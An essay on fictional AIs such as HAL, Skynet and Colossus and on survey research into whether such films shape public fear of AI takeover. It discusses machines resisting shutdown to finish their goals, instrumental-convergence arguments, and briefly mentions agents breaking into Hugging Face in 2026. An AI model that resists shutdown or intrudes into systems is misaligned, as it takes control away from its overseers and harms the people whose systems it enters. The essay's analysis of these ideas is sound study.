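Famous plots may not be typical. Osawa and colleagues asked Japanese science fiction critics and a writer to choose 115 fictional AIs from works released between 1912 and 2019. Experts then scored each AI's friendliness to humans on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. A statistical analysis grouped the AIs into four types.

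| Type | Number | Average friendliness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 46 | 0.84 | Astro Boy |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet |
| Unintelligent machines | 18 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |
| Helpers such as vehicles | 26 | 0.56 | HAL |

Weighting these averages by the number of AIs in each type gives 0.73 for the whole collection, so the typical AI in it is fairly friendly. Skynet is an exception within a friendly type. But Osawa and colleagues do not report how many of the 115 are friendly, and an average near the middle could come from a mixture of devoted servants and killers. They also looked for variety, and 48% of the collection is Japanese. Only seven of the AIs first appeared in films, compared with 93 in novels. The scores describe what writers have imagined, but most people have seen far more science fiction than they have read.

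Films seem to be more evenly divided. Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots and found that the robots tend to be either extremely sociable or violent, with the sociable ones slightly more common. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article in the newsletter Stat Significant, covers far more films in much less depth. It uses a model trained to classify over 24,000 plot summaries from Wikipedia, and reports that AI characters are villains about half the time and that this share has held steady for seventy years. It doesn't report how often the model agreed with a human reader. The article also finds AI characters in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade, more than in earlier decades. If both results are right, hostile and friendly AI characters have both become more common in films.

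In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to sort the synopses of 113 films into groups of passages with similar vocabulary. The group they named "antagonist" holds 27.07% of the classified text, and the group they named "support" holds 22.11%. The antagonist passages come mainly from the *Terminator* series and share words such as "gun" and "truck", while the support passages come mainly from *Star Wars* and share words such as "ship" and "imperial". The percentages are shares of text, not of films, so they depend partly on how much the synopsis writers wrote about each chase or space battle.

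In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) report the most negative figure. They used a language model to list, from memory, important decisions that machines make in 824 works, and asked people which decisions they would want a machine to make. The fictional machines' choices matched the human votes only 21.2% of the time. But plots depend on bad decisions, so a robot that is helpful for most of a film and kills someone near the end will score very badly. The human votes also cover only 51 questions. The model's output was unreliable too. It described Skynet as attacking to preserve the planet, when Skynet attacks because it considers people a threat to itself.

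Taken together, the counts suggest that friendly machines are at least about as common in fiction as hostile ones, but the hostile ones are better remembered. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other science fiction, and HAL came next. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) asked why the killer-robot uprising had become so prominent in politics when Hollywood offers so many other stories about robots. She suspected that people picked this story because they were already worried about machines that kill on their own. If she was right, Skynet is famous partly because people were already afraid. The counts cannot test her suggestion, because they do not measure what audiences felt beforehand.

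### Motives, minds and endings

People who write about AI risk often complain that critics confuse their arguments with film plots. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) objects that the machines in popular films are malevolent, whereas nearly all serious authors fear machines that are indifferent to people. Stephen Hawking made the same distinction with the example of someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an ants' nest without hating the ants.

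| Source | Motive | Conscious? | Body | Speed | Do people win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | Revenge for rejection | Yes | One body of flesh | Years | Nobody does |
| *R.U.R.* | Contempt for human masters | Partly | Many bodies of artificial flesh | Years of dependence, then a quick revolt | No |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Human welfare | Unclear | Computers | Gradual | They hardly notice losing |
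| *2001* | The mission and survival | Apparently | A spaceship | Hours | Yes, with one survivor |
| *Colossus* | Preventing war | Unclear | A sealed computer with missiles | Days | No |
| *The Terminator* | Survival | Yes, in the sequel | A network with robot soldiers | An instant decision, then decades of war | Yes |
| *The Matrix* | Energy and control | Yes | Many machines | The war is long over | Some escape |
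| *Ex Machina* | Freedom | Left open | One humanoid robot | A week | No, but only a few people lose |
| Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument | Almost any goal that people obstruct | Not required | Not required | Disputed | Not if the machine is capable enough |

Eden's contrast fits the two oldest stories best. Hatred or contempt is the main motive in *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, and neither has a mechanical villain. In the later works, the machines mostly harm people who are in their way or whose bodies they can use. Some machines also hate people, as Ava hates Nathan and one program in *The Matrix* loathes humanity, but these plots would work nearly as well without the hatred. Eden himself calls the machines in *2001* and *Ex Machina* subtler and more rational than those in the films about robot uprisings.

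The stories and the argument differ more sharply over consciousness and bodies. In the second Terminator film, the war starts when Skynet becomes self-aware, as though self-awareness made it dangerous. Omohundro's chess robot would be dangerous with only a goal and a good enough model of the world. Film-makers also need something they can show on screen. An assassin with a metal skeleton makes a better villain than a program that quietly persuades an official to leave it running, and a chase makes a better film than a disaster that nobody sees coming. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, Bostrom argued that people overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that would make good stories, which he called "good-story bias". He pointed out that films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly with no one left to fight back. The bias also favours human victory, though neither Čapek's play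 nor *Colossus* ends with one.

HAL is the usual example of a machine with conflicting instructions. His makers built him to report information accurately, but the mission planners told him to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and his colleague. In the film, a recorded message played shortly after HAL's disconnection reveals that, apart from the sleeping crew, only he knew the purpose during the voyage. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, explained the conflict in his novel of the same name, in which the strain of lying leads HAL to make mistakes.

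The conflict explains HAL's error better than it explains the murders. A machine caught between two orders might get stuck, as Asimov's robot does beside its pool. HAL starts killing after he learns that the astronauts may disconnect him, and he tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to let Bowman jeopardise it. Omohundro described this reasoning forty years later. But in the novel, Clarke writes that HAL has never slept and so takes disconnection for death. The story doesn't separate these two motives, so a critic who thinks that film machines simply have human instincts can cite HAL's fear, and someone who sees instrumental convergence in the plot can cite his mission.

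Colossus is closer to the arguments, especially Wiener's. Its designers wanted a machine that would prevent war and that nobody could interfere with, and they got one. It would be odd to call Colossus malicious, because it does what it was built to do. But it isn't indifferent either, since it promises to end famine and disease and cares whether people love it. Asimov's economic computers also take control for humanity's benefit. Sorting machines into malicious and indifferent leaves out well-meaning rulers that nobody can remove, though Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes covers them quite well.

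Skluug compares Skynet to real worries about AI. The comparison is right about the outcome, but less clearly right about the motive. The films give Skynet no goal that its survival would serve, so it seems to value survival for its own sake. Zador and LeCun's objection about survival instincts therefore applies to Skynet as the films describe it. The objection would not apply to a defence computer that resisted shutdown because it couldn't defend the country while switched off, and one line of dialogue would be enough to give Skynet that motive.

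Even the closest of these stories lacks the argument's generality. Instrumental convergence is a claim about machines with very different goals, but a plot can show only one machine with the goal its author chose.

### Who borrowed from whom

*The Terminator* cannot be the origin of the fear of a machine takeover, since it came out 121 years after Butler's letter. Fiction could still be the origin, because Victor Frankenstein's worry about a manufactured race that might end humanity is 45 years older than the letter. Since then, people arguing about AI risk and storytellers have repeatedly taken material from each other.

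In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler expanded the argument of his 1863 letter into three chapters called "The Book of the Machines," which present a scholar's treatise. The novel's narrator is a traveller who finds a country whose inhabitants treat his watch as a dangerous object. He learns that the scholar once persuaded them to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler also included a reply from another Erewhonian scholar, who regards machines as extra limbs that people wear outside their bodies, so that a man with a spade has lengthened his forearm.

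Turing knew these chapters. He listed them among the references of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), his paper on whether machines can think, and named *Erewhon* again in a lecture in Manchester the following year. He doesn't seem to have needed the novel for his reasoning, which differed from Butler's, but it gave him a picture of machines in control that his audience might recognise. Butler's argument, which had first appeared in a New Zealand newspaper, reached Turing's lecture through a satirical novel.

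Wiener drew more on fiction. *God and Golem, Inc.* retells "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which an English couple get a dried paw that grants wishes and ask it for £200. Machinery at the factory where their son works then kills him, and the company sends a man to tell them it will pay them £200. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, the couple got what they asked for but not what they wanted. Wiener also used Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who can start a magic broom fetching water but can't stop it. Both are tales of magic without robots, and critics who trace AI fears to science fiction rarely mention them.

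Just after stating his condition that the machine must be docile, Good remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. He added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He then advised Kubrick on *2001*. In the novel, Clarke credits Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky with a fictional discovery in the 1980s that makes HAL's brain possible. HAL is therefore not evidence that novelists and scientists reached the same worry independently.

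Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote novels. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers revive an ancient superintelligence from an archive, and it destroys them and spreads across the galaxy. The next year he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA, predicting that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and complained that Good had not pursued its worst consequence. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also suggested that science fiction writers had been the first to feel the problem in practice, because when they tried to write realistic stories about the further future, they couldn't see past the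 arrival of minds greater than their own.

In 2014, Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote a newspaper article about the dangers of AI. They timed it to the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind survives inside a computer. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so might be our worst mistake ever. They credited Good with the idea of machines that improve their own design, and noted that Vinge called the result a "singularity" and Depp's character called it "transcendence". Their reasons came from Good rather than the film. Its plot barely fits their warning, since Depp's character is a copied human being and they were writing about machines that people build.

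More recently, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, advised Alex Garland on *Ex Machina*, and Garland has said that a book by Shanahan on consciousness influenced the script.

The table gives an early story and an early argument for each of four ideas.

| Idea | An early story | An early argument |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial beings could displace humanity | *Frankenstein* (1818) | Butler (1863) |
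| A powerful agent grants the wish but not the intention | "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), and much older folk tales | Wiener (1960) |
| Machines design machines better than themselves | John W. Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Good (1959 lecture, 1965 paper) |
| A machine resists shutdown in order to finish its task | *2001* (1968) | Omohundro (2008) |

In every row of the table, the story is older than the argument, but it isn't necessarily the argument's source. Wiener clearly took his example from Jacobs, and Good knew that science fiction had raised the problem of control, but Omohundro derived his drives from the economic theory of rational choice. The general idea of artificial beings replacing humanity appeared in fiction before anyone argued for it. LeCun is wrong if he means that the alarm began with films, though it does owe something to fiction.

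### Films in politics

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have had to deal with *The Terminator* for years. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leaders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and observed its main events, because scholars had often asserted that popular culture influences world politics but had rarely gathered evidence. In *The Skynet Factor*, her summary for Good Authority, she argues that the campaigners were worried about real military robots that further removed people from decisions about whom to attack, and she rejects the claim that they were reacting to hype. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers, had raised the issue in 2009 with a mission statement that doesn't mention science fiction.

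The campaigners' account of what moved them isn't conclusive, because their opponents accused them of exaggeration, which gave them a motive to play down the films. The mission statement is better evidence that the case could be made without fiction, though it doesn't show what first made its signatories uneasy. The campaign's fear also differs from the fear of an AI takeover, since a weapon that attacks the wrong village on its own may still be serving the army that launched it.

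Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, attributes most of the science fiction framing to journalists and independent bloggers rather than to the campaigning organisations. Campaigners did sometimes use it, mainly as a way of handling an audience. In 2014, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a piece on its website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and another for Human Rights Watch saying that science fiction might become reality. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns whom Duck of Minerva quotes, thought it effective to acknowledge the obvious link to science fiction at the start, then drop it and turn to the real world. Carpenter also noticed that jokes about films could ease the tension between people who disagreed about the weapons.

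A film can also prompt a politician to ask a question. In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan in *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. The general told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year. The film seems to have led to the inquiry, but the case for the directive was based on what the officials found.

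The report about Joe Biden is weaker evidence of influence. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI, Josh Boak and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine with its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

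Reed was at least partly joking, and his remark implies that the worry came first. He also told the reporters that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from three seconds of speech. The order addressed those concerns by calling for guidance on labelling AI-generated content, and larger ones by requiring companies to share the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems with the government.

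## What people mention when they are asked about AI

Most people leave no record of their ideas about AI unless a researcher asks, and how often they mention science fiction depends heavily on the question.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), analysed an online survey of 1,078 people in the UK. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered in their own words. Only 14, about 2%, mentioned fiction, and *The Terminator* came up twice. Far more, 156, talked about robots. Cave and colleagues think this is partly because films usually give AI a body, so fiction may have influenced some answers that don't mention it.

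In Budapest, Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students about the future of AI and robots, and 50 of them (83%) brought up science fiction without being prompted. Only 15 said they liked the genre. But the interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the interviewers asked students to imagine a very bad future 50 to 100 years away. People can define AI for a friend without telling a story, but they are much more likely to borrow one to describe the distant future because they have no experience of it.

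In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 US residents to describe AI in one word (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). Robots or androids were the most common answer, at 36.7%, and 20.4% named something that already existed, such as computers or speech recognition. Another 11.0% named a future technology, often a fictional machine such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000. Only 6.6% chose a worrying word, such as "evil" or "surveillance".

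### The Budapest interviews

Vicsek and Pinter held 30 interviews with students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 30 with different students between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or worked in IT.

When the interviewers asked students to describe a very negative future, many thought first of *The Terminator*, while others mentioned *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. One described a world in flames, where people fight robots and then live under a robot dictatorship. He said this was probably from a film, but he didn't know the title. About a third of the students sometimes gave a title instead of a description. One answered just "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest.

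Not all of the 50 students who mentioned science fiction were talking about takeover, so that number is not a count of students who fear a machine uprising. One student mentioned *WALL-E* because she worried that machines would do everything and leave people feeling useless. Another brought up films in which people become emotionally attached to robots, and said she couldn't imagine feeling that way herself.

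Most students did not expect the films to come true. They thought film-makers exaggerate because audiences want conflict, and they usually put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. But only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two highly realistic. The typical student believed the films exaggerate a real problem and that a milder version might well happen. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI.

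More than half the students said the negative future was easier to talk about than the positive one. Some said the positive one was easier, but Vicsek and Pinter suspect wishful thinking in some of these cases, because the students said they wanted to stay optimistic. When describing a positive future, students hoped for cures, better schools and robots that wash the dishes, but most gave few details, and the world they described was often much like the present with less housework. They made only a handful of references to fiction here, to *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*.

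Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it mainly to a lack of stories about good futures. That is plausible, and several students gave the same explanation. But disasters may be easier to describe even for people who have never seen a film about one. A war with robots has a beginning, two sides and an outcome, while a world where things go well has no obvious plot. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to interview people who grew up with few dystopian stories, but they would be hard to find in Budapest.

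The students interviewed after ChatGPT appeared relied less on films. In the first wave, many had used nothing more advanced than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and some didn't consider it real AI. By the second wave, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by software. Some students thought ChatGPT's fluent writing made the films more believable, while others thought using it showed how much the films exaggerate.

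Vicsek and Pinter do not report how many students mentioned films in each wave, so the size of the decline is unknown. Personal use of AI may not fully explain the decline, because the two waves involved different students and, by the second, AI had been constantly in the news for about two years. Both waves took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so students interviewed now might mention that incident instead of a film.

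### Fiction as shorthand

The idea that people use fiction as shorthand comes from earlier research on other technologies. In *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) report on 20 discussion groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Together, the participants named more than 40 books and films.

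About half the groups mentioned Frankenstein, but people used the name for different purposes. Some used it to mean that scientists were arrogant or were creating life artificially. One woman said the word "Frankenfoods" made her laugh because it reminded her of scare stories about monster carrots chasing people down the street. A researcher who only counted references to Frankenstein would have treated her remark as evidence of a fear that she was mocking.

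Because most groups discussed all three technologies, Hughes and Kitzinger could compare how the same people talked about each. Nanotechnology had the strongest connection with fiction but worried people least. Some participants had come across it only in *Star Trek* and similar programmes. GM food worried people most, yet they could hardly think of any fiction about it when the researchers asked, though someone eventually suggested *Jack and the Beanstalk*. It bothered them that large companies were behind GM food and that nobody had consulted the public, and they remembered earlier food scares such as mad cow disease.

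This is good evidence that people can worry about a technology without help from films, and that learning about one from films doesn't always make them worry. Films may still have a considerable effect on fears of AI. Three technologies are too few to establish a pattern, and the groups remembered much of the fiction about nanotechnology as hopeful, with tiny machines that heal people, whereas the best-known stories about AI are darker. AI also gets a great deal of attention in both fiction and the news, which makes it more like cloning than like the other two technologies.

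Most participants in the cloning discussions knew the difference between films and facts, and some tried to talk themselves out of associations they thought ignorant. Fiction had the most influence on what people believed when they knew almost nothing else about the subject. The only group that clearly confused films with facts had never heard of stem cell research and had learned about human cloning from films. Its members assumed that a clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and even blink at the same moment. After the researcher explained the science, they concluded that films had misled them.

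Participants who took a frightening story seriously usually gave a real event as their reason, such as the nuclear bomb, Nazi atrocities or thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Hughes and Kitzinger conclude that fiction helped people picture a danger, while history gave them grounds for believing in it. They also warn that what people say about fiction may partly be a "performance of identity", a way of presenting themselves as intelligent viewers. Participants in a group discussion may therefore have mentioned the nuclear bomb because it is a more respectable reason than a film.

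Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because blaming films for public worries lets them avoid answering those worries. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a review of research on fiction, AI and robots, describes Kitzinger's argument. Pintér, who also worked on the Budapest interviews, concludes that fiction gives people a framework for thinking about AI, but that its effect on them is complex and depends on context.

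### Where people heard about AI

Much less is known about how people first encountered the idea of an AI takeover. Cave and colleagues showed respondents eight short statements about AI and asked whether they had heard each one "in the media or in conversation". One statement, labelled "Uprising", was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, and 44% of respondents had heard it. On ten-point scales, 45% chose one of the three scores indicating the most concern about it, and 30% chose one of the three indicating the highest likelihood.

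Those figures do not distinguish films from news, since both count as media. They also overstate fear of takeover, because a computer could become more powerful than people without escaping their control. More people, 55%, had heard that machines might replace humans in jobs and relationships, and 51% were concerned about it.

Awareness of the "Uprising" statement was higher among people with more education and income (47.1%) than among those with less (38.7%). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often illustrate stories about AI with the robot from *The Terminator*. They had expected the tabloids to spread the idea among less educated readers. Some readers may have known the picture well but not connected it with an abstract statement about computers and power. The researchers don't report whether people who had heard the statement were more concerned than those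 who hadn't, and they call for research into where people get such ideas.

Nader and colleagues asked respondents directly about sources. Respondents could choose several answers to each of these questions, so the numbers in each row can total more than 1,222.

| Question | Answers, with the number of people who chose them |
|---|---|
| Where do you get your information about AI? | The news 572; entertainment 560; social sources 475; other sources 59 |
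| What images come to mind? | Helpful robots 647; killer robots 527; self-aware robots 427; a disembodied voice 382; massive screens 287; childlike robots 228; a romantic partner 179 |
| What can AI do? | Replace human jobs 624; run surveillance on people 532; take over the world 228; feel emotion 87 |

Entertainment was almost as common a source as the news. But while 43% of respondents associated AI with killer robots, only 19% thought that AI could take over the world, even though the question was only whether this was possible.

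Respondents also found the portrayal of AI in *2001: A Space Odyssey* more realistic than that in the *Terminator* series. For *2001*, 43.8% called it realistic and 34.7% unrealistic, compared with 35.1% and 48.5% for *Terminator*.

Nader and colleagues found no significant difference in belief in an AI takeover between people who named entertainment as a source and those who didn't. If films gave people this belief, those who named entertainment should have been more likely to hold it. People who named entertainment were more likely to believe AI could replace jobs and run surveillance, with odds 1.39 times as high for both beliefs. But so were people who named the news, with odds 1.45 times as high for jobs and 1.57 times as high for surveillance.

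Some of these links may come from how people fill in questionnaires. People who tick boxes freely will tend to tick more sources and more abilities, and this alone would link every source with every ability. That makes the missing link between entertainment and takeover more striking. There could still be a small difference, because with 560 people who named entertainment and 662 who did not, only a gap of about 4.4 percentage points or more would have counted as significant.

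### Do people who find films realistic expect a takeover?

Nader and colleagues draw a different conclusion about people who think that entertainment portrays AI realistically. They report that these people were 1.3 times more likely to believe AI could take over the world, and that the result was significant, with a p-value of 0.005. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two beliefs were actually unrelated. The paper prints these counts:

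| Does entertainment portray AI realistically? | AI could take over the world | Did not choose this | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 108 | 347 | 455 |
| No | 33 | 142 | 175 |

Among those who answered yes, 23.7% thought AI could take over, compared with 18.9% of those who answered no. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of holding the belief in the two groups, is

(108 × 142) / (347 × 33) = 15,336 / 11,451 ≈ 1.34.

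This matches the published 1.3. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.87 to 2.07, which includes 1, the ratio that would mean no difference.

The p-value comes from a chi-square test, which compares the counts with what one would expect if the beliefs were unrelated. In that case, both rows should have the same share of believers as the whole table, which is 141 out of 630, or 22.4%. The expected counts are then 101.8 and 353.2 in the first row, and 39.2 and 135.8 in the second. Each real count differs from the expected one by 6.17. Squaring this difference, dividing it by each expected count and adding the results gives

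6.17²/101.8 + 6.17²/353.2 + 6.17²/39.2 + 6.17²/135.8 ≈ 1.73.

For a table of this size, a total of 1.73 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. A p-value of 0.005 would require a total of about 7.9.

The table leaves out 592 of the 1,222 respondents, who presumably answered "neither" when asked about realism. If they all did, 87 people in that group, or 14.7%, thought AI could take over. Testing the three groups together gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is significant but doesn't match the printed figure. This result also wouldn't support the published comparison, because people who found the portrayals unrealistic would be almost exactly at the sample average, and the clearest contrast would be between people who found them realistic and those who answered "neither". According to the paper, the researchers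 ran no chi-square tests on questions with several possible answers, yet the takeover belief comes from such a question.

Some of the paper's other comparisons hold up. People who found the portrayals realistic were less likely than those who didn't to think AI could replace jobs (54% against 69%). Among people who took a side on the future of AI, they were also more likely to be optimistic (83% against 64%). Finding films about AI realistic was therefore more clearly linked to optimism than to fear of a takeover.

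Even a solid link between finding AI takeover films realistic and believing that AI could take over the world would not show that the films had persuaded anyone. People who already believe in that possibility will find a film about it more realistic.

### What people cannot report about themselves

In Budapest, Vicsek and Pinter asked the students directly whether science fiction had influenced them. Only eight said it hadn't, and seven of those eight (88%) had brought it up without a prompt. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that even people who think themselves unaffected may still draw on fiction. But the students who denied any influence brought it up about as often as the other 52, of whom 43 (83%) did. The interviews are consistent with the eight being wrong about themselves, but also with their being right and mentioning *The Terminator* only because everyone knows it.

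Students who said that films had influenced them may also have been wrong. They can't know from memory how afraid they would be without the films. Someone frightened by a news report may later attribute the fear to a film because the film is easier to remember. In the British discussion groups, most people said that frightening fiction didn't affect them but readily believed that it affected others, such as children and less mature viewers. If most people in a population say this, many of them must be wrong, either about themselves or about the others.

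People also have trouble remembering where they first met an idea. The student who described a robot dictatorship couldn't name the film it came from, and may have been remembering several. Another, who didn't watch science fiction, said she knew about takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet, but she couldn't say where the people making the jokes had got the idea.

Philosophical arguments barely appear in this research, partly because none of the researchers asked people whether they had ever heard a reason to expect a takeover. In the American survey, someone who had read Bostrom's book could have ticked "other sources", and someone who had read about it in a newspaper would have ticked "the news". The low number of people who chose "other sources" is therefore weak evidence of how far the arguments have spread.

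Before their survey, Nader and colleagues held discussion groups with students and staff at the University of Texas, and an argument came up in one of them. After watching clips from *Terminator 2*, one participant said that a real disaster would look nothing like the films. It would more likely come from a superintelligent AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" and destroyed the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is very close to Bostrom's paperclip machine. In the survey, this participant could only have ticked "take over the world", the same option as someone thinking of Skynet.

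## Whether people who watch more science fiction are more afraid

People can't reliably report what made them afraid of AI, but researchers can compare the fears of people who watch a lot of science fiction with those of people who watch little. In a large American survey in 2015, heavy viewers were very slightly more afraid of robots and AI. In another in 2020, science fiction fans were, if anything, keener on AI than other people.

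### Cultivation

Such comparisons are usually based on cultivation theory, the hypothesis that long exposure to a medium's usual portrayals shifts beliefs about the real world towards those portrayals. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in 1976. *Optimus Primed*, an article on how media shape ideas about robots, quotes their claim that television was likely to be the main source of the repeated symbols shared by a huge and varied public.

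Gerbner's best-known example was crime. Television dramas contain far more violence than most people's lives, and he argued that heavy viewers come to think the world is more dangerous than it is, even if they don't believe any particular programme. According to *Optimus Primed*, people remember situations from the screen and use the ones that come to mind most easily to interpret what happens around them. Someone who has never met a robot but has watched many of them attack people on screen has mostly those attacks to draw on when thinking about robots.

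Cultivation works only if the portrayals are fairly consistent. Crime dramas all show plenty of crime, but friendly machines are at least about as common in science fiction as hostile ones. Someone who watches *Star Wars* every week and someone who watches *The Terminator* every week would report watching science fiction equally often. Cultivation therefore makes no clear prediction about science fiction as a whole, although it predicts that people who mostly watch films about hostile machines will become more afraid of such machines.

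People who watch more science fiction could be more afraid of AI because the films frighten them, or because anxious people choose frightening films. Films could also affect fear without producing an overall link, if hostile robots frighten some viewers and friendly ones reassure others.

### A very small link in 2015

Liang and Lee (2017) analysed answers from 1,541 American adults who took the Chapman Survey of American Fears online in May 2015. Respondents rated their fear of four things from 1 ("not afraid") to 4 ("very afraid"). *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) lists these as robots that decide and act for themselves, robots taking over people's jobs, AI in general, and people relying on AI to do work.

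The average was 1.93, just below "slightly afraid". Liang and Lee then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. The groups were not afraid (44%), slightly afraid (30%), afraid (16.5%) and very afraid (9.5%). The last two groups make up their headline figure of 26% with heightened fear. They also give a simpler breakdown of the scores, but its percentages add up to 107, so it can't be used to check these figures.

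None of the four items mentions machines ruling or killing people, and one is about jobs, so the results don't show that a quarter of Americans feared a machine takeover in 2015. People who gave one item a high rating usually gave the others high ratings too, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.85, so the scale can't separate fear of unemployment from fear of machines that act on their own. The figure is also old. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce.

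The measure of viewing is even rougher. Respondents said how often they watched television shows and films related to science fiction, fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so someone who often watched vampire romances but no science fiction would have counted as heavily exposed.

The correlation between this kind of viewing and fear was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the differences in fear that viewing can account for, about 0.4%. The share was also about 0.4% after Liang and Lee allowed for sex, age, education, income and employment.

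The fear scores had a standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary, of 0.90. A person whose viewing is one standard deviation above average should therefore score about

0.06 × 0.90 ≈ 0.05

points higher on the four-point scale. Women scored 0.14 points higher than men, and people who had stopped at high school scored 0.31 points higher than those with a bachelor's degree or more. If viewing and fear both followed bell curves, about 52% of people who watched more than average would also be more afraid than average, compared with 48% of those who watched less.

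The link is statistically significant because the sample is large. The data are reasonably compatible with correlations from about 0.01 to 0.11, and even 0.11 would account for only just over 1% of the differences in fear. A better measure of viewing might show a stronger link, since random error in a measure weakens its correlations. If random error made up half the variation in viewing scores, the true correlation would be about 0.085 (0.06 / √0.5), which is still small.

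A link this weak could easily arise without any influence from films. Fear of robots and AI had a correlation of 0.25 with fear of loneliness. If fear of loneliness were linked equally strongly with viewing, perhaps because lonely people watch more television in the evenings, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, between viewing and fear of robots. Fear of robots and AI also correlated with fear of drones (0.36) and of unemployment (0.23), which suggests that some respondents were simply more fearful than others. Liang and Lee conclude that media exposure can influence how people regard robots. That may be true, but these other explanations would fit their data equally well.

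### What comes to mind first

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, had better data because they followed the same people over time. From 17 to 27 March 2020, the National Opinion Research Center interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the study, and it interviewed 1,205 of them again that autumn.

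In March, the interviewers asked people what first came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. Two coders sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could belong to more than one.

| First thought | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General remarks about science and technology, such as "robots" | 935 | 48% |
| Pandora's box frame | 260 | 13% |
| Science fiction | 203 | 11% |
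| Real examples and uses, such as Alexa | 174 | 9% |
| Social progress | 172 | 9% |

The Pandora's box frame presents a technology as releasing harms that cannot be controlled. Of the 260 people who used it, 56 mentioned a takeover or the end of the world, 39 mentioned surveillance and 38 mentioned job losses. So about 3% of the whole sample thought first of a takeover or the end of the world. *The Terminator* or Skynet came up in 35 answers, *I, Robot* in 15 and HAL or *2001* in 10.

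Only 1% of respondents both used the Pandora's box frame and mentioned science fiction. If the two were unrelated, about 1.4% would have done both by chance, so people who mentioned science fiction were no more likely than others to describe an uncontrollable danger. However, many answers were a single word, and someone who typed only "Skynet" may well have been thinking of a takeover.

Brewer and colleagues also asked how often people watched science fiction and followed technology news, with four possible answers from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up in following technology news multiplied the odds of using the Pandora's box frame by 1.34. Each step up in watching science fiction multiplied them by about 0.90, which is not significantly different from 1.

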